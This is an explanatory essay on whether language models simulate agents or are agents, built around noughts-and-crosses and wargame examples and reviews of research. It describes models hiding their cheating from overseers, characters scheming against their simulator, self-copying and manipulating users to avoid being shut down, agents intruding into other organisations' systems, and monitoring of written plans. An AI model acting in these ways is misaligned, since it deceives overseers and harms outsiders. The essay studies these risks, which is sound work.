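A more general way to test for fusion is to give several models the same personas and see whether the model or the persona makes more difference. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) did this on a simulated social network in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They used five open models from different developers and took the personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each persona consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. Across 214 simulations, they changed which model played which persona and counted the comments each post received.

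| Models in the simulation | Variation explained by the model | Variation explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b played it and 8.9 when Mistral's Magistral-Small did. From the wording of the posts, a classifier could identify the model 92 per cent of the time and the persona 33 per cent of the time. There were so many personas that 33 per cent is still 14 times the rate expected from guessing.

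These results fit the fusion view, since the model's identity shows through whatever persona it plays. They show much less about agency, because Roytburg and Ippolito measured popularity and style, and a novelist can have a recognisable style in every character's dialogue without sharing any character's aims. The personas were also rather thin, and since they all came from accounts of AI agents, they may not have differed much. Personas with stronger contrasts, such as a pacifist and a conqueror, would be a fairer test of how much the persona matters. Roytburg and Ippolito also use "base model" to mean the chat model behind an account, so the study can't show how much of each model's influence comes from post-training.

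### Losing on purpose

Suppose a user asks a post-trained model to lose at noughts and crosses because the user's daughter is learning the game and needs encouragement. Unlike AlphaZero, the model can take this request into account, and the three views differ about what it will do.

On the selection view, the assistant should lose willingly, because it is a helpful character and losing is helpful here. Playing O, it should leave threats unblocked and perhaps make its mistakes look natural. When it fails to lose, it should be from lack of skill, such as not seeing which square lets the girl win. Earlier training to win at noughts and crosses shouldn't matter much, because an obliging character would win when asked to play and still lose when asked to lose.

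On the optimiser view, how O responds to a request to lose depends on what training rewarded. If training rewarded wins, O should sometimes block or complete a line despite the request. If it rewarded satisfied users, O should lose in whatever way users like best, perhaps after a close game. On the fusion view, the wording around the request should change the model's talk but have little effect on its moves, whether it is asked to lose as a careful player, a small child or a pirate.

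To test some of these predictions against each other, an experimenter could train two copies of a chat model, only one of them with rewards for winning at noughts and crosses, and then ask both to lose several hundred games. If the copy trained to win kept blocking its opponent, it might have acquired a goal, or only a habit of playing certain squares. Rada and Lisý's disguised version, in which players claim numbers instead of squares, would help to tell these apart, because a goal of winning should persist there, unlike a habit tied to the squares.

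### Changing sides

Suppose the model plays Austria for twenty turns of Conquer Europe, and the user then proposes swapping sides, so that the model plays France. On the selection view, the new ruler of France should fight for France as hard as the old ruler of Austria fought for Austria, though she may know more about Austria's plans than she should, because they are still in the context. On the fusion view, little should change except the names, and both rulers should write similar letters and favour similar campaigns. On the optimiser view, the outcome again depends on the reward. A model with a lasting attachment to Austria's success might play France half-heartedly, or favour Austria in the referee's rulings.

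A model whose only goal is to finish on the winning side would switch sides readily, so after the swap it would behave like a simulator. The user could detect such a model more easily by announcing the swap ten turns in advance, in a message outside the story. The simulated ruler of Austria wouldn't know about this message and would have every reason to keep defending her country, but a model trying to win the whole game would have a reason to start losing Austrian provinces on turn eleven.

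However, a sly human player would do the same, so the model might only be simulating someone who is good at games. To test this, the experimenter could vary the description of whoever is writing Austria's part, from a competitive player to a historian who cares only about what the real ruler would have done. If Austria collapses only when the competitive player is writing, selection explains the result well. If Austria's armies also withdraw when the historian is writing, and do so more often in models with more training on winning, the plan is much harder to attribute to the character.

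## Is a simulated agent a real agent, and does the difference make it safer?

A simulated player who completes a line in noughts and crosses has won the game, because a move only requires naming a free square on one's turn, and text can do that. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, because a storm needs water and a computer model of one contains only numbers.

In Conquer Europe, some of what the ruler of Austria does is only simulated and some of it is real. She conquers no territory, because her armies exist only in the text. But her letter to the user is a real letter, and if the user leaves Milan undefended because of it, it has persuaded a real person. Whether her agency is more like the simulated storm or the real move depends on what it takes to have a goal.

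### Goals as good predictions

Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but both would take far too long. The player instead assumes that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. He holds that beliefs are perfectly objective, but that we can discern them only by adopting this strategy and confirm them only by its success. On this view, once the strategy works, there is no further question of whether the computer *really* wants to win.

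The invented probabilities for noughts and crosses show how much the strategy can help. When O must block at 9 and six squares are free, an observer who knows nothing about O and gives each square an equal chance has an average log loss of 1.79. If the observer assumes that the careful player wants to stop X, and so gives her moves the right probabilities, the loss falls to 0.49. For the small child, even the right probabilities only lower it to 1.77. In this position, a goal explains the careful player's moves well but hardly explains the child's, though the child might show a goal elsewhere, such as completing her own lines.

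The same reasoning doesn't justify attributing the goal of making O win to the network, since the network will write X's moves or Tom's defeat just as readily. So under the intentional stance, the goal belongs to the character, as it does in the simulator view. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for people who work on AI safety, recommends that they stop arguing about whether a system will "be an agent" and ask how much sense it makes to consider it one. That question suits O because her agency varies with how she is described.

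*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the stance is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. What a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. If a tester tells a model writing Austria's letters that France has secretly surrendered, and the next letter is triumphant, the tester can't easily tell whether the model believes the news or is playing along.

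Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett are more sceptical in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*. They argue that we must be able to pick an agent out from its surroundings and recognise it again later. A language model keeps no record between calls, can answer the same prompt differently each time, and may change its behaviour after a small change in wording. These are good reasons not to treat the model as one agent with settled goals, but they are weaker against a character in a single conversation. The transcript serves as that character's record, and a careful O who blocks nine times out of ten is more consistent than many human players.

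### Acting, but not for itself

Shanahan and colleagues don't think successful prediction is enough to show that a simulated agent is a real one. They say a chat program acts but "doesn't act for itself", and the character only plays the part of someone who acts for themselves.

They still want to explain the character's behaviour, and falsehoods are their main example. If the program is making things up, its answers should vary widely when regenerated. If it is playing an honest character whose information is out of date, the answers should agree. A deceptive character's answers may agree too, but should change with the listener. Suppose a dishonest car dealer has two customers, one who knows only a car's mileage and another who knows only its age. The dealer will probably lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so a tester who plays both customers can expose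 the deception. In Conquer Europe, the user could similarly ask Austria where her army is going, writing as France in one copy of the game and as Bavaria in another.

Someone taking the intentional stance would make the same predictions about what the ruler will do. The two views disagree about whether having a goal requires anything more. In his later paper, Shanahan says a chat agent has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory, and therefore no self worth preserving. He allows that a longer life and a persistent memory might make it more legitimate to speak of an agent's needs and desires.

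What he finds missing is relevant to some questions, such as whether deleting the ruler's game would wrong her, which depends on whether anything matters to her. Whether she will break the truce doesn't depend on that, and safety researchers usually have to answer questions of this second kind. The definition of an agent used so far, as something whose behaviour is well explained by its choosing actions to further a goal, is also consistent with Dennett's view. By that definition the careful O is a real agent, though a very limited one.

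### Which entity would have the mind?

If there is a mind here, it isn't obvious what has it, and Beckmann and Butlin review the candidates. The trained network behaves so differently from one conversation to the next that no single set of beliefs and desires seems to fit it. A particular computer is no better a candidate, because companies often spread a conversation over several machines and run many conversations on each. The virtual instance, meaning the network as it runs through one conversation on whatever hardware, is a stronger candidate. The persona is another, and they describe two versions of it. The four main views lead to different answers about Conquer Europe.

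| View | What the mind would be | If the model swaps Austria for France | If the user starts a new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network | Same mind | Same mind |
| Virtual instance | The network's run through one conversation | Same mind | New mind |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | New mind only if the persona changes | New mind |
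| Model-persona | The mechanisms in the network that produce one persona | New mind only if the persona changes | Same mind if the persona returns |

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the idea that any mind lasts through a conversation, because he thinks little more than the transcript connects one run of the network with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each run also draws on activations from earlier tokens. They calculate that the prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

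They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B with a conversation in which the model had come to speak as a conscious being. They altered the stored activations for the model's own earlier replies without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always said it was a language model. The model therefore relies on those activations to stay in character. But Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights normally determine the activations, and the software usually rebuilds them from that transcript and those weights when a conversation moves to a new server.

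The table uses the term "persona" rather than "character" because Beckmann and Butlin think most characters are too shallow to be minds. A persona is a stable set of values and traits that recurs across conversations, such as the assistant's. A role is a shallower performance that a persona puts on. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Berczi and Kim in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the part did not. The ruler of Austria is most likely a role that the assistant plays, so on the persona views she has no mind of her own. The evidence that personas have clear boundaries is still partial, and without them the model-persona view would lose most of its appeal.

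These distinctions also matter for safety. Deleting a conversation removes a dangerous goal that belongs only to that conversation, but a goal that belongs to a persona can come back in any conversation that evokes the persona.

### When the orders are real

Suppose a developer connects Conquer Europe to tools, so that software carries out some of the ruler's orders instead of passing them to the referee. When the ruler writes to a French minister, a program emails a real person, and when she bribes him, another program moves money out of the user's bank account. The network still gives the same probabilities for the same text, and only the software that reads its output has changed.

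Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one then starts to look "a little moot". They point out that someone who has sent real money to a real account would take little comfort in learning that the fraudster was only a role.

Real tools also replace the referee, who could let even a silly plan succeed. Now the email may bounce, or the minister may call the police. An incompetent schemer is therefore less dangerous in the world than in the story. But a competent one can learn from the real replies, which enter the context and affect her next order. That makes her more of an agent than she was when the referee could let her succeed whatever she did.

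The context may not show which of a model's orders are real, since an email and a fictional letter look much the same there. A base model that launches nuclear strikes in a wargame, as GPT-4's did, may be continuing a thriller, and it would write the same continuation if its answers controlled real equipment.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. A test that developers set up as an exercise can therefore harm outsiders, whether or not the agents are simulated. The incidents don't show whether the goal belonged to a character, to the network or to neither, because the intrusion could look the same in each case. To find out, researchers would have to vary the character while keeping the task fixed.

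### Five routes to goal-directed behaviour

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has listed five ways a language model could produce goal-directed behaviour, each of which has a counterpart in noughts and crosses.

1. The model imitates an agent, for example by writing O's moves as a careful player would make them.
2. Someone uses the model to predict which actions would have led to a chosen result. The prompt says that O won, and the model fills in O's moves.
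3. The network plans internally to make better predictions, and the planning carries over to other situations in unpredictable ways.
4. Developers train the model to achieve a goal, for example by rewarding it when O wins.
5. A separate program asks the model to predict the consequences of several moves, and chooses the move with the best forecast.

Only imitation has to involve a simulated agent. Asking for actions that lead to a result, as users of a Decision Transformer do, will often produce a simulated agent too, since if O won a game, O was probably trying to win. But it could also produce the moves of a child who won by luck. Training for reward might select a character for the model to simulate, or it might turn the network itself into an agent, and the evidence so far doesn't show which.

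If the network plans internally, the network itself would be the agent. Christiano argued that any predictor has to choose what to compute and what to store for later. A network that made some of these choices by predicting their effects might do better than one that followed fixed rules, and training would then favour it. Such a network could acquire a goal other than prediction and keep predicting well only because this served that goal. It would then also have a reason to pass safety tests. Christiano considered this more speculative than the dangers from deliberate training or search, and said that nobody had yet seen a concerning example.

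The separate program is the clearest case of an agent without a character. Suppose this program, which might be only ten lines long, tries each of O's six legal moves and has the model forecast how often O would avoid defeat. If the forecast is 40 per cent for square 9 and 5 per cent for every other square, it plays 9. If the user then says that three in a row loses, the forecasts change, and so does the move. The whole system adapts its behaviour to the effects of its actions, which was the test for an agent in *Discovering Agents*, even though the model only makes forecasts.

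So the reply "it's only a character" applies to one of the five routes at best. Christiano thought imitation posed little risk as long as the model imitated someone with good intentions. But he feared people would turn to riskier methods because they get more done, especially once models outperform humans. He also expected real systems to mix the routes, and commercial agents already combine at least two of them, imitation and training for reward.

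### The case for reassurance

A user can easily get rid of a character by ending the game, rewriting the ruler's description or starting again with a pacifist. This is an advantage over an agent whose goal is spread through the weights, but developers can easily lose it. If the software saves the ruler's notes and loads them into the next conversation, much of the character survives the end of the game. The emails she sent remain whether or not her notes are saved.

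It may also be easy to find out what a character wants. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue this about programs that repeatedly call a language model and store the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in a file as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each have a written life story, a record of memories and a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes, and anyone could have read his plan in the file.

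Such agents could avoid some familiar failures of training for reward. Researchers once rewarded an AI system for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping that it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to flip the brick over instead. A developer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and a good language model can recognize that flipping it doesn't satisfy the instruction.

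Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then estimate how much this could reduce the risk that humanity loses control of artificial general intelligence. They start from an analysis by Carlsmith that rests on six propositions. Because they ask about the risk once such an intelligence exists, they use only the last four and multiply Carlsmith's probabilities for those:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

The factors are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then meet inputs that make them seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents reduce the first and third "very substantially" and the second "moderately". If those words mean a tenfold reduction and a halving, the risk falls to

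0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005,

or 0.05 per cent. If they mean reductions of a half and a quarter, it falls only to about 1.9 per cent. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 40 because of how one translates a few words into numbers. The calculation illustrates the argument but adds no evidence for it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument must also address the possibility that the underlying model has its own goals. A future model might write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves those goals. They answer that the model isn't told that its output drives an agent. They also argue that its weights don't change during use, so it would have to save any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

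The first answer is weaker now, because developers train some models on records of AI systems carrying out tasks, and a prompt that describes a set of tools gives the model a strong hint about its position. The point about memory is better, but it assumes that the model writes honest notes. In the programming experiment described earlier, a model that researchers had penalised for reasoning about cheating kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an earlier finding that models sometimes leave out of their written reasoning what really influenced an answer. They reply that they couldn't reproduce it with GPT-4, but that result doesn't show that a model will write honest notes if its training has rewarded it for leaving things out.

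Readable plans are still useful. If the ruler writes "March on Milan when the passes clear" in a private note in January, a second program could read it and stop the invasion in time. Developers would first have to check that such notes guide her actions, by editing them and seeing whether her actions change. Otherwise, they could wrongly conclude from harmless notes that she is safe.

### Could a character work against its simulator?

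Martín Soto doubts that a model is much safer for simulating an agent instead of being one. He argues that a sufficiently capable simulated agent could treat the language model as part of its environment, behave deceptively so that the model keeps simulating it, and try to gain power in the outside world. He accepts that the extra barrier between the character and the world might make this less likely, but he wouldn't rely on it, because he expects the step from the model to the world to be harder than the step from the character to the model. *Agentic GPT simulations*, a short post labelled highly speculative, describes a hypothetical character who realises that GPT is simulating it and copies itself to other computers.

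That post also claims that a simulation of an intelligent agent is no different from the agent itself, which goes too far. A model can predict roughly what a grandmaster would play without being able to beat one. And the network does all the thinking for the ruler of Austria. While the network writes the referee's report, she can influence the report only through what is already in the context. She will scheme against her simulator only if the network predicts that someone like her would, and only as skilfully as the network can.

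But the network may well predict it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that an AI that turns on humans to save itself is a stock figure of science fiction, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, so a model has plenty of examples to imitate. Soto can therefore be dangerous without a hidden agent, as long as the network is capable, the context calls for this kind of character, and she has some way to act.

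How dangerous she would be also depends on what she takes herself to be. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that such a character might try to preserve the computers it runs on, the process that serves all its users, or just the current conversation. To protect a data centre, the ruler would need tools, accurate knowledge and many correct steps in a row. It would be far easier to manipulate a user into continuing the conversation. She could end every letter on a cliffhanger, which requires no tools and which the user might take for good writing.

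### A harmful plan that nobody wanted

Soto's character wants something, but in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the forum writer Veedrac argues that a plan can be dangerous even if nothing that produced it wants to cause harm. In the story, a user asks a very capable text predictor for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that prompts the same model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

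The model produced the program because it was good at answering questions, not because it planned to escape or gain power. Veedrac then imagines what might happen if the user ran the program. Some copies of the model detect poor coordination among the copies and write code to improve it. The programs multiply, start keeping records and become a self-improving system devoted to paperclips. Veedrac accepts that this system could count as an agent, and claims only that the process can start without one.

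A commenter on the post objected that agency and the power to optimise are clearly not independent on any reasonable definitions. The story gives this objection some support, because the model wrote its answers as a smart and helpful assistant, and Veedrac explains the program partly as something that assistant would have thought of. So a simulated agent was present from the start, though it wanted only to help. The program is also a crude form of Christiano's fifth route, since it generates possible actions and pursues them, though it doesn't compare their forecasts first.

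The early part of the story is much more believable than the end. Language models write programs that call language models every day. The self-improving system at the end depends on a long run of code working without human help, and Veedrac admits that it might crash. But the early part is enough to make the point. A user could ask for the surest way to win at noughts and crosses online and get a program that opens a second account and plays against itself, even if nobody involved wanted to cheat.

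In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. That safeguard disappears when software runs the model's code automatically. If Conquer Europe has real tools, the developer should therefore check every order from the ruler and every report from the referee before it takes effect. Even a referee with no ambitions could empty the user's bank account by reporting that the Austrian treasury has paid its debts.
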